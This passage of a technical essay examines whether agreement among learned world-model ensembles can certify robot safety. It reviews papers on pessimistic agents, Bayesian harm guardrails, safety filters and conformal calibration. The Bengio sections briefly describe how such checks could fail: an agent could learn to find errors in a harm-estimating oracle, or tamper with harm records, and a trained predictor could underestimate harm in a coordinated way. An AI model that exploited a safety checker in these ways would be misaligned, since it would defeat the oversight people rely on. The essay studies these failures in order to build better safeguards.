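Dethier accepts that agreement is unhelpful for most open questions in climate science, but attributes this to the kind of question being asked. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is an example. If the question is whether it lies between 1.5 and 4.5°C, the two possible answers exclude each other, so agreement can favour "yes" when every model's estimate falls in that range. If the question is which range it lies in, estimates that all fall between 1.5 and 4.5°C also fall between 1 and 5°C, so the models agree on both ranges and their agreement cannot favour one over the other.

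"The robot stays upright for the next two seconds" is a claim of the first kind. The only alternative is that the robot falls, and it cannot do both under any plan. Agreement among the models can therefore support the claim, and the likelihood ratio determines how strongly.

The claim "the error is under 2 cm" looks similar but usually belongs with the overlapping ranges. Suppose the five members predict that a foot will land between 29.9 and 30.1 cm ahead, with an average of 30. They agree that it will land within 2 cm of that average, but they also agree on 1 cm and 5 cm, so their agreement gives no reason to choose 2. The range is centred on the members' own average, so members whose predictions are close together will agree on it wherever the foot really lands. Only the closeness of their predictions is informative, and measured errors are needed to establish how well that closeness predicts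 accuracy. Even if the real landing point behaved exactly like a sixth member's prediction, it would fall outside the range of the five predictions a third of the time.

The 2 cm claim becomes a yes-or-no question if the task fixes the range in advance, for example by requiring the foot to land on a beam that lies between 28 and 32 cm ahead. Agreement among the models can then count as evidence.

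Choosing between overlapping ranges requires knowing how wrong each source can be. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin estimated Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, by thirteen different methods. According to Dethier, their agreement was powerful evidence because Perrin knew roughly how large each experiment's error could be, so only one range was compatible with all the results. Climate scientists do not know their models' errors well enough to reason this way. ANYmal's engineers can measure their models' errors for short predictions of ordinary walking, but not for falls.

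Dethier recommends statistical methods that use the whole distribution of the models' estimates, not just the fact that they agree. For learned ensembles, this means using the spread of their predictions. The spread for the ANYmal robot was far too small until Singh rescaled it using measured errors.

Many safety properties limit a probability, for example to at most one fall in a thousand runs. If a regulator sets the limit, a policy either meets it or doesn't, but agreement is poor evidence of which. A policy that falls once in 2,000 runs and one that falls once in 200 both stay upright in almost every run. Five ensemble members that predict "upright" for a typical run would do so for either policy, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

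### What an additional model contributes

Bayes' rule also shows which new member would be worth adding. Suppose five members already predict "upright", and a sixth would do so for 95 percent of safe plans. If the sixth is another network trained on the same recording, it might also predict "upright" for 95 percent of the falls that the other five missed. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing. If the sixth is a physics simulator that would predict "upright" for only 20 percent of those falls, its agreement has a ratio of 4.75. A simulator that tends to predict a fall where the others wrongly predict "upright" is worth adding even if it is no more accurate overall.

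*Climate Science* applies a related idea, from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, to measurements of past warming. On Schupbach's account, a further agreeing result is valuable if it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier ones. Estimates of global temperature change agree across different methods, data and research teams, so it is hard to explain the warming trend as a product of any one method, dataset or team. Parker counts this agreement as good evidence, unlike the agreement among climate projections. For ANYmal, the most important rival explanation is that the members agree because they learned from the same recording. Adding a model trained from another random start cannot rule that out, but adding one that learned from a different floor or from recorded falls might.

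## When unanimity would prove a safety property

If all the models predict that a plan is safe, their agreement proves that it is, rather than just making it more likely, provided that the models include every hypothesis consistent with the data and one of those hypotheses is true. Several proposals for safe AI use a version of this argument that requires every sufficiently plausible hypothesis instead of every consistent one, but their theorems still require much more than a trained ensemble provides.

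### The proof and an example

Let C be the set of all consistent hypotheses and h the true one. If every hypothesis in C implies that a plan is safe, then h does too, because h belongs to C. Since h is true, the plan is safe.

The hypotheses don't have to be independent or equally plausible. The conclusion also holds for a plan that an optimiser picked out of millions, because no plan can be safe under every hypothesis in C and unsafe under h.

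A small wheeled robot brakes on a tabletop by locking its wheels. Engineers assume that it slides c·v² cm, where v is its speed in metres per second and c is an unknown constant. They brake once from 1 metre per second and measure a slide of between 15 and 20 cm, so c lies between 15 and 20. From 2 metres per second, the robot must slide between 60 and 80 cm. If the edge of the table is 100 cm away, every value of c consistent with the measurement implies that the robot stops in time, even though nobody has tested that speed. If the edge is 70 cm away, some of those values imply that it stops in time and others that it slides off.

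The proof fails if the set of hypotheses is incomplete. Three models with c equal to 15.5, 16 and 16.5 all predict a slide of less than 70 cm, but if c is 19, the robot slides 76 cm. The proof also fails if an assumption is false. If the wheels grip less well at higher speeds, no single value of c fits both speeds. The robot might then slide 110 cm, even though every hypothesis consistent with the first test predicts that it will stop before the edge at 1 metre.

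Engineers can guard against false assumptions by including more hypotheses, but unanimity then becomes rarer. Suppose they allow the distance to be c·vᵖ, with p anywhere between 2 and 3. The same test result is now consistent with a slide of up to 160 cm at 2 metres per second, so the hypotheses disagree about whether the slide would reach the edge at 1 metre. If the engineers allow any relation between speed and distance, the test at 1 metre per second places no limit on the slide at 2 metres per second.

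In learning theory, the set of hypotheses consistent with the data is called the *version space*, a term Tom Mitchell introduced in the 1970s. If the data contain no errors and the true hypothesis is in the version space, a learner that answers only when all the hypotheses in that space agree never makes a mistake. In 1988, Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan studied learners of this kind, which may answer "I don't know" but must never be wrong.

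Fereshte Khani, Martin Rinard and Percy Liang applied the unanimity rule in 2016 to a program that translates sentences into formal expressions. They showed that if consistent linear models differ at all in their predictions for an input, two models drawn at random from the whole set will almost certainly differ. Comparing two models can therefore show whether infinitely many agree, but only if the two are drawn at random from the whole consistent set and even a tiny difference counts as disagreement. An ensemble of neural networks with a threshold for disagreement meets neither condition.

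### The largest disagreement between two consistent models

Real recordings are noisy, so "consistent" has to mean that a model fits the data almost as well as the best one. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) use this definition in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* to analyse a version of MOReL. Their set of consistent models contains every model whose error on the recording is within a margin of the lowest error, and they choose the margin so that the set includes the true dynamics and rewards with high probability.

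A state-action pair is then known if no two models in the set differ there by more than a small number ξ, counting both the reward and the next state. Because the set contains the true model, every model in the set is within ξ of the truth at a known pair. For such a set, this proves premise 2 of the argument from agreement, that the error is small where the models agree.

MOReL's code also uses the largest difference between any two models, but it compares four trained networks instead of all consistent models. A result proved by Li, Misra and colleagues shows how much this matters in environments with finitely many states and actions, where a model can assign any value to each state-action pair separately. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. If the data never cover a pair, a consistent model's reward there can be changed to −1 if it is positive and to 1 otherwise. The altered model fits the data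 exactly as well as the original, but the two differ by at least 1 at that pair.

In this setting, the models consistent with the data never all agree about anything outside it, so an ensemble that does agree there is missing consistent models that would disagree.

Agreement limited to recorded situations can still be useful. A sufficiently pessimistic planner keeps the robot in those situations, so the robot is safe if the recording contains only safe states. In one test of this effect, researchers trained policies on deliberately wrong rewards. On a dataset from a simulated walking robot, ATAC, a method with no world model, scored 87 when trained on the true rewards and 73 when trained with their signs reversed. Imitating the recorded actions scored 68.

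ANYmal's recording contains no falls, so a policy that stayed within the recorded situations should not fall either. But ANYmal's 45 measurements almost never repeat exactly, so engineers would have to decide which new states are close enough to recorded ones. In doing so, they would again be making an assumption about situations without data.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that considers far more hypotheses than any ensemble. It starts with a prior probability for each world model in a large, possibly infinite set. It also has a mentor, either a human or a policy that the designers trust. At each step it does the following:

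1. It updates the probability of every world model using everything it has observed.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until together they have more than a fraction β of the total probability, such as 95 percent.
3. It finds the policy with the highest expected return in the worst of these models.
4. It lets the mentor act instead if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every policy has a worst-case return of zero.

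Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let E be any such event that a sufficiently fast program could recognise from the agent's history, such as a first fall. With at least the following probability, the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice of action:

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world model, and c is a second model's prior probability divided by w. The second model is identical to the true one until E happens, after which every reward is zero.

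Until E happens, the two models predict every observation equally well, so no evidence can change the ratio between their probabilities. The probability of the true model is unlikely to fall far below w. The second model therefore stays among those the agent considers if β is close enough to 1. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case return of zero, so the agent chooses another action or leaves the choice to the mentor.

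The required β can be very close to 1. If w is one in a thousand and c is one in a hundred, limiting the risk to 1 percent requires a β of at least 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone before the agent takes over would help, because the observations would raise the probability of the true model.

The protection in this theorem comes from disagreement among the agent's models. For every unprecedented event of the permitted kind, the agent considers a model in which that event is a disaster, so its models never unanimously predict that the event is harmless. An ensemble trained on ANYmal's recording contains such a model only by luck, because training rewards each network for fitting upright walking and does not favour networks that predict trouble beyond the recorded angles.

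The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. But the agent also avoids harmless events that have no precedent until the mentor causes them. Cohen and Hutter prove that it nevertheless earns at least as much reward as the mentor in the long run, and that it asks for help less and less often. It can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

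These performance results give no time limit, and the safety result protects against a catastrophe only if the mentor doesn't cause it. The theorems also assume that the true environment is among the world models. Cohen and Hutter suggest making this assumption harmless by using a very large set, such as all world models of a certain computable kind. But calculating the probabilities of so many models is infeasible, and they present the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

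### The most cautious plausible theory

A related proposal leaves the choice of actions to another system and only checks them for danger. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a committee of wise people, each with a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the probability of harm, the result may be lower than the correct member's estimate. The highest estimate, however, can never be below the correct one. Suppose nine of ten members put the risk of an action at 0.1 percent and the tenth puts it at 50 percent. The average is about 5 percent, which is far too low if the tenth member is right.

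Real theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues rank them by their probability given the data. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories they keep.

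The proof follows the probability p of the true theory as data arrive. After an observation z, Bayes' rule changes 1/p to

(1/p) × P(z) / P*(z),

where P*(z) is the probability of z under the true theory and P(z) is its average probability under all the theories, weighted by their plausibility. The observations come from the true theory, so the expected value of P(z)/P*(z) is the sum of P(z) over the possible observations, which is at most 1. On average, 1/p therefore never rises.

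A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability is such a quantity, so that probability has at most a 5 percent chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its prior. If α is below a twentieth of the prior, the true theory has at least a 95 percent chance of always staying in the set.

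This guarantee holds for all times and all actions at once, so a planner that searches for actions with low estimated risk cannot find one that breaks the bound, provided the true theory is in the set and the calculation is exact. With a trained ensemble, such a search makes the planner more likely to choose actions whose risk the models underestimate together.

### The price in caution

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten visible features that are either on or off, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the payout. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all are equally probable at the start. Each reward also contains random noise. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a limit, so the most profitable levers also tend to be the most dangerous.

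For a δ of 5 percent, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The check then drops a theory only when the theories ranked above it are together about 20,000 times as probable. With an α of 0.1, the set would contain only ten of the 1,024 theories before the first pull and would have about a 1 percent chance of including the true one. Such a set resembles a small ensemble of theories that fit the data, with no particular reason to expect the true one to be among them.

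The team ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls, with different values of α and different limits on the acceptable risk per pull. When α was close to 0, the check rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. For pulls with a true 50 percent chance of an explosion, the estimated risk was usually too low when α was large. Intermediate values of α gave results similar to those of a check that averages over all theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The averaging check prevented all explosions when the risk limit was low, but allowed many when the limit was higher.

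A correct bound on the risk of each action also has to be strict enough to keep the risk over the whole run low. If every pull carries a 10 percent risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 93 percent.

The first open problem the paper lists is excessive caution. No matter how much data the system collects, some simple theory may fit all of it and still predict harm from a harmless action. A second problem is that in any realistic system, a neural network would have to estimate the theories' probabilities, and its estimates would contain errors. If the agent proposing actions learned to find those errors, the protection against a searching planner would no longer hold.

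### Harm and recorded harm

Some hypotheses make identical predictions about all the data but differ on safety. Bengio and colleagues describe two such theories, one that predicts whether harm occurs and one that predicts whether the system records harm. While the recording works, both theories fit every observation equally well, so no amount of data can show which is right. If the recording fails, the data will match the theory about records, and the correct theory about harm will lose probability.

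With a small enough α, the set contains both theories as long as the recording has not failed. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering with the record as harmful, the agent could avoid the first act of tampering.

An ordinary ensemble lacks this protection, because all its members train on the same recorded labels. If a sensor fault had left some falls unlabelled, all the members would learn the same wrong definition of a fall. They could then agree that a plan is safe because they correctly predict that no fall would be recorded, even though the robot would fall.

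### A predictor trained to match the posterior

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper in this line, describes a design called Scientist AI. Its core is a Predictor, which estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Developers would train it to match the Bayesian posterior over causal models of the world, given a fixed dataset. A guardrail would block an output if the Predictor estimated that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

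The 2026 paper still assumes realizability, meaning that the set must contain at least one correct causal model. It defends this assumption on the grounds that the set includes models written as computer programs of any length, which could express every known scientific theory. However, such a broad set also contains models in which untested actions lead to disaster. The models therefore cannot be unanimous about those actions, and the estimated risk depends on the prior probability assigned to the models that predict disaster.

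The guardrail avoids this problem by using the posterior probability of harm, which averages over the models. In the committee illustration, this is the vote, not the view of the most worried member. A correct theory with little support can therefore be outvoted, although a strict threshold makes that less likely.

The main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. It has the form

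P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by similar training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the risk would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers.

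The theorem measures harm by the posterior's probabilities, not by what would really happen. The paper leaves open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to capture the relevant hazards, and it excludes honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. If ANYmal's networks share errors about falls, those errors are of this kind. Even if the theorem applied to every member of an ensemble, the members could still agree on a wrong prediction about a situation missing from the data.

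### How many approvals would be enough

Engineers cannot list every consistent network, but they can draw a sample. Suppose, generously, that the members are independent draws from a distribution that fairly represents the worlds the robot might be in. If a plan would fail in a fraction p of those worlds, the chance that all k members predict success is

(1 − p)ᵏ.

If this chance is 5 percent or less, unanimous approval excludes that value of p at 95 percent confidence.

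| Unanimous approvals | Failure probabilities excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | Above 45% |
| 7 | Above 35% |
| 59 | Above 5% |
| 299 | Above 1% |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% |

Ensembles used for planning typically have four to ten members. A plan that all seven members of an ensemble approve could still fail in a third of the possible worlds. Engineers who already had good reasons to trust the plan could draw a stronger conclusion, but most of their confidence would come from those reasons rather than from the ensemble's agreement.

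The table applies to a plan that someone chose before consulting the members. If a planner tries 1,000 plans and submits one that all members approve, a bad plan has 1,000 chances to pass. Dividing the permitted 5 percent by 1,000 corrects for this. Excluding failure probabilities above 1 percent then takes 986 approvals instead of 299, or 1,673 if the planner tries a million plans. With truly independent draws, adding members can therefore compensate for even a very wide search.

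Separately trained networks sample the models that their training can produce, not the possible worlds, so they are not draws of this kind. The altered models in the proof about MOReL fit the recorded data as well as any trained network does, but nothing in ordinary training steers networks toward them.

### When none of the hypotheses is true

If realizability fails, even a perfect sample from the posterior can be unanimous and wrong. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and two false theories. Suppose one theory gives heads a probability of 90 percent, the other gives it 10 percent, and both start out equally probable. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by nine, and each tail divides them by nine.

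After 55 heads and 45 tails, the posterior odds are 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to one, that heads comes up 90 percent of the time rather than 10 percent. Seven models drawn from this posterior would almost certainly all predict 90 percent. Yet a fair coin produces a lead of ten or more, in either direction, in about 37 percent of runs of 100 tosses. The lead keeps changing sides as the tosses continue, so the nearly certain prediction keeps switching between 90 and 10 percent.

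Bayes' rule compares the theories only with each other, so it cannot show that both are bad. Comparing their predictions with the data can. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, 100 flips should produce about 90 heads, not 55. Engineers can make this check for ordinary walking, but not for falls they have not recorded.

ANYmal's networks are in a similar position to the two coin theories. Their inputs include neither the floor nor the temperature of the motors, so no setting of their weights reproduces the real dynamics exactly in all conditions. A safety claim can do with less than an exact match. Suppose that at least one member, without anyone knowing which, has a total variation error of at most ε at every step of the plan. The bound on the probability of failure from MOPO's lemma then applies to that member, so over n steps

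P(failure) ≤ (highest probability of failure that any member predicts) + nε.

This requirement is as strict as MOPO's own bound. If at most one 100-step run in a thousand may end in a fall, the predicted average speed of the joint in the earlier example can be off by only about 0.0000125 radians per second, even if every ensemble member predicts no risk.

### Larger and deliberately varied ensembles

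Larger networks can represent more functions, so some setting of their weights is more likely to come close to the truth. But the set of networks that fit the recording also grows, and a few ensemble members cover a smaller share of it. Members with different architectures or training data cover more of the set, although nobody can tell from their agreement how much remains uncovered.

Engineers can also search for disagreement directly. For a given plan, they could train an extra member to fit the recording as well as the others do while predicting that the plan fails. RAMBO and ARMOR do something similar with return instead of failure. If the search finds such a member, the recording doesn't establish that the plan is safe. If a thorough search finds none, that is better evidence of safety than agreement among networks not trained to disagree.

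However, a sufficiently flexible network will almost always succeed, because it can predict a fall in any state that the recording doesn't cover. The search would then reject every new plan, much as the slot-machine check rejected almost every lever when α was close to 0. To get a useful answer, engineers have to restrict the dynamics that the extra member can represent. For example, they could fix the equations of mechanics and let only floor friction and motor strength vary within set ranges.

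If the robot stayed upright for every combination of values in those ranges, unanimity would prove the property for every world the ranges describe. Testing a few sampled combinations would not be enough, because the robot could fall at a combination between them. In the braking example, the longest slide always occurs at the largest value of c, so checking that one value covers the whole range. This shortcut rarely works for a walking robot. It can trip when friction is high and slip when friction is low, so a verifier would have to cover the interior of the range as well as its ends. Even a complete check would not rule out a fall caused by a loose foot pad or any other fault that the engineers left out of the equations.

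## Safety filters and calibration on data from the real system

Engineers can use an ensemble to approve plans in advance and to check actions while a robot is running. A *safety filter* is a program that checks each action a policy proposes and replaces any that could lead to failure. An uncertainty-aware filter also treats strong disagreement between ensemble members as a failure, so it steers the robot away from situations the model hasn't learned to predict. MOReL uses the same idea when it trains a policy, but a filter can guard any policy, including a human operator. Some developers also calibrate their filters on held-out data.

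### One filter, step by step

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a filter called UNISafe for robots that see through cameras. In one of their tasks, a simulated arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block lands on the bottom one. The method has six steps:

1. Train a world model on recorded images, actions and failure labels. It compresses the images into a latent state z and predicts the next one. A classifier ℓ(z) is negative if the state looks like a failure.
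2. Freeze this model and train five more networks to predict its next latent state. Their disagreement u is the entropy of their combined prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions, so noise that all five predict does not count.
3. Choose a threshold ε for u, using held-out recordings.
4. Give each imagined step a score, the lower of ℓ(z) and κ(ε − u), where κ is a positive constant. The score is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if disagreement exceeds ε.
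5. Train a value function V and a fallback policy inside the model, so that V(z) is the lower of the score at z and the best V the robot can reach in the next step.
6. While the robot runs, check each proposed action. If u exceeds ε or the next state's value is too low, the fallback policy takes over. If its action also exceeds ε, the robot stops.

Step 5 lets the filter act early. V(z) is the worst score the robot will get if it acts optimally from z onwards, so V(z) is negative once the robot can no longer avoid a failure, even if that failure is still some way off.

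The first test used a simulated car whose 1,000 recorded runs never entered the dangerous zone, so the classifier had no failures to learn from. The filter still correctly classified 95 percent of the unsafe states and 93 percent of the safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it caught to 43 percent. A version that measured only how similar the predicted latent state was to the training data caught 56 percent, because imagined rollouts tend to drift back towards states like those in the training data.

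For the block task, the team ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Share filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, using the variance of the members' means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but one run in five still failed. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, the team replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in fewer of these replays with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures.

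These results are observations, and the only formal guarantee concerns the threshold in step 3. Seo and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers one component, not the whole filter. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it. They warn that the model's predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations. All five networks take their input from the same encoder, so their disagreement cannot reveal what the encoder leaves out.

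### Filters for robots that are still learning

A robot that learns by trial and error needs protection before it has a good model. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dyna-SAuR, a method that starts with initial data and an ensemble of seven models. A state and action count as *certain* if the uncertainty from the models' disagreement is below a threshold. Dyna-SAuR trains a filter inside the model to avoid both failures and uncertain regions, then trains a policy under that filter in the real environment. The new data enlarge the certain region, so the next filter can be less strict.

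During training, the filter earns 1 for each step that is safe and certain. If it leaves that region, it loses 1/(1 − γ), or 100 points with a discount factor of 0.99, and the run ends. If Q is the filter's expected return, the expected number of steps T before this happens satisfies

E[T] ≥ log((1 − (1 − γ)Q)/2) / log γ.

One theorem guarantees an average of at least 298 steps in the learned model when Q is 90. The guarantee carries over to the real environment only as far as the model is accurate in the certain region, and in practice a network estimates Q. An average also allows some very early failures. The paper's other theorem describes how the filter divides possible actions into allowed and forbidden ones, and does not cover the real environment.

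Eisele and colleagues tested the accuracy assumption on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They compared five successive models from one training run with the true simulator, on a grid of states and 32 actions per state. Every prediction in the certain region had an error below 0.01, and the model was accurate in a much larger area outside it. The cart failed at most once in each of ten training runs. Both the cart and a simulated two-legged walker had at least two orders of magnitude fewer failures than with established methods.

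The cart needed 30,000 steps of initial data and the walker 4 million, all collected without safety constraints. The failure counts exclude any failures during this collection. The density of these data may explain why agreement was such a good guide to accuracy.

A predictive safety filter instead calculates where the robot could end up over the next few steps. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) build one called UPSi from an ensemble in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*. It surrounds the predicted path with a tube that widens as noise accumulates. The whole tube must stay in the region that is safe and where predictions are certain, and it must end in a set of states where a controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. UPSi then chooses the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

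The paper proves that the tube contains every state the real system can reach, assuming that the environment has bounded noise and smooth dynamics. The proof also assumes that, in the certain region, the ensemble members do not underestimate the noise and have negligible bias. This last condition is equivalent to premise 2 of the argument from agreement, because it requires the shared error to be close to zero where the members agree. Frauenknecht and colleagues again rely on the networks having enough capacity.

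UPSi measures certainty as the predicted noise variance divided by the total variance. In the earlier example, where five members predict a joint speed of about 2 radians per second, this ratio is 0.25/0.254, or 98 percent. The ratio is just as high if the foot slips and the true speed is 5 radians per second. That speed would lie outside the tube unless the noise allowance were large enough to include it.

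In a cart-and-pole simulation, the tube contained all 100,000 paths when the team knew the constants in the theorem. These constants are often unknown, so the filter the team tested uses a simpler tube and checks certainty only along its centre. The team acknowledges that these simplifications break the formal guarantees. In eight training runs on each of three simulated tasks, learning with this filter led to fewer violations than learning with an earlier ensemble filter that ignored disagreement, and returns matched those of unfiltered learning. The improvement was larger for the cart and a drone than for a simple pendulum.

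### Setting limits from measured errors

Engineers don't have to assume that the shared error is negligible if they can measure errors on the real system. *Split conformal prediction*, the most common form of conformal prediction, turns measured errors into an interval. Suppose ANYmal's engineers hold back 99 recorded transitions from training and want an interval that contains the true joint speed 90 percent of the time:

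1. They run the ensemble on each held-out transition and record a score, here the distance between the average prediction and the measured speed.
2. They sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. With n scores and a permitted miss rate α, they pick the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here this is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.3.
4. For a new prediction of 2.0, they report an interval from 1.7 to 2.3.

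The guarantee holds if the new transition is *exchangeable* with the held-out ones, meaning that all orderings of the 100 transitions are equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. With a probability of at least 90 percent, the score is among the 90 lowest, in which case the interval contains the true speed.

This argument does not depend on how good the ensemble is. If all five members share a large error, the held-out scores are large and the interval is wide. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies the method to learned dynamics for this reason.

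Disagreement can still help shape the interval. If engineers divide each error by the spread before sorting, the interval becomes wider where the members disagree. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) similarly uses a learned covariance to set only the shape of the error region, and uses held-out errors to set its size. Singh's rescaling of the ANYmal spread followed the same logic.

UNISafe calibrates disagreement instead of error. For the block task, it takes the 95th percentile of disagreement in each of 100 held-out runs and sets ε to the 96th smallest of these values. A new run of the same kind has at least a 95 percent chance of exceeding ε in at most 5 percent of its steps. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many errors the filter catches. Five identical networks would satisfy the guarantee with ε set to zero, but their filter would never detect an unfamiliar situation.

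Engineers need recorded hazards to limit how many a safety filter misses. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three filters calibrated to miss only a chosen share of hazards, and each missed about that share. ANYmal's engineers have no recorded falls to use for this calibration.

The guarantee also holds only on average across possible calibration samples, so the rate for any one sample can be lower. The Jenga threshold was set using 30 runs, with a target of 90 percent. With a sample of that size, there is about a 4 percent chance that the true rate is below 80 percent.

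### Rare events, new policies and whole runs

A 90 percent coverage guarantee can hold even if the interval fails in every case that matters for safety. Suppose 1 percent of ANYmal's steps are slips. If the interval contains the true speed in 91 percent of the other steps and in none of the slips, overall coverage is still 90 percent. Engineers can calibrate the interval separately for slips, but only if they have recorded enough of them.

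The guarantee also depends on the policy. Mittal and Gupta tested this with a world model that predicts image features for a real robot arm (*Calibrated for Which Policy?*, 2026). They calibrated it on recorded transitions that favoured small movements, then tested it on transitions that favoured large ones, where its errors were larger. The shift in the table is the total variation distance between the calibration and test distributions.

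| Shift | Coverage, ordinary calibration | Coverage, weighted calibration | Effective number of calibration transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.25 | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 0.46 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 0.64 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

The weighted method gives more importance to held-out errors in situations that the new policy reaches more often. For state s and action a, the weight is

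w(s, a) = [d_new(s) / d_old(s)] × [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)]

where d is how often a policy visits the state and π is how often it takes the action there. Engineers can estimate w by training a classifier to distinguish the two policies' states and actions, without measuring any outcomes under the new policy. Mittal and Gupta prove that an error in the weights lowers the guaranteed coverage by at most the total variation distance between the intended distribution and the one the weights describe.

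The correction requires that the physics stay the same and that the old data include every kind of situation the new policy reaches. The test met both conditions because it reweighted 192 recorded transitions instead of running a new policy. The weights also depended on a single number, the size of the movement. If a new policy tips the ANYmal robot over, reweighting can't account for the fall, because the recording contains no errors from falling.

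A planner makes this worse because it may choose actions that look good only because of prediction errors. *Pixels to Proofs* therefore keeps the planner close to the calibration data, but its guarantee still assumes that errors under the planner are exchangeable with the calibration errors. To support this assumption, the paper uses calibration data collected from runs with varied starting states and goals.

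In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that trained mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its training data didn't include the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes updating safety certificates as the policy changes and treating such routes as uncertified until the certificates cover them. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) extends conformal prediction to the distribution shifts that policy updates cause.

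Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, widens the interval after each miss and narrows it after each success. This keeps the long-run miss rate near its target even if conditions change. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) applies the approach to systems in operation. Because the interval widens only after a miss, the approach is poorly suited to failures such as falls, where a single miss can cause serious harm.

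Single-step guarantees are too weak for a whole run. If each of 100 steps may miss 10 percent of the time, the permitted misses add up to 1,000 percent, so nothing is guaranteed for the run. To guarantee 90 percent over the run, each step needs 99.9 percent, which takes at least 999 held-out transitions. Successive transitions in a recording are also not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before.

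One solution is to treat each run as one data point, scored by its largest error. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) calibrates model error on complete trajectories under a given control policy and derives safety guarantees for a limited period. Scoring whole runs requires far more data. An hour of ANYmal's walking contains 180 stretches of 20 seconds, and the smallest miss rate that 180 scores can support is 1 in 181. Supporting a rate of 1 in 1,000 requires 999 stretches, or about five and a half hours of walking under the policy the engineers want to certify.

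### Safety properties that the model cannot see

Even perfectly calibrated predictions are useless for checking a safety property that engineers cannot read from them (premise 4 of the argument from agreement). For example, none of the 45 numbers in ANYmal's state gives its position. To check whether it stays on a platform, engineers would have to add up predicted velocities, and a constant error of 1 centimetre per second would put the position off by 20 centimetres after 20 seconds.

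Latent states make the problem harder because nobody chooses what they contain. Wang and colleagues note that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the robot needs to know to act safely.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a safety filter on a real robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With a colour camera alone, it failed in 17 of 20 trials. When the world model also received infrared images, the filter succeeded every time.

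In a second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour images showed a spill once it had happened, but not whether the bottle was full beforehand. The model that used only colour images predicted less than a 20 percent chance of a spill for over half of the action sequences that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model made this mistake for only one sequence.

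Neither experiment tested agreement, but ensemble members trained on the same colour images would all have lacked this information and could have agreed that the action was safe.

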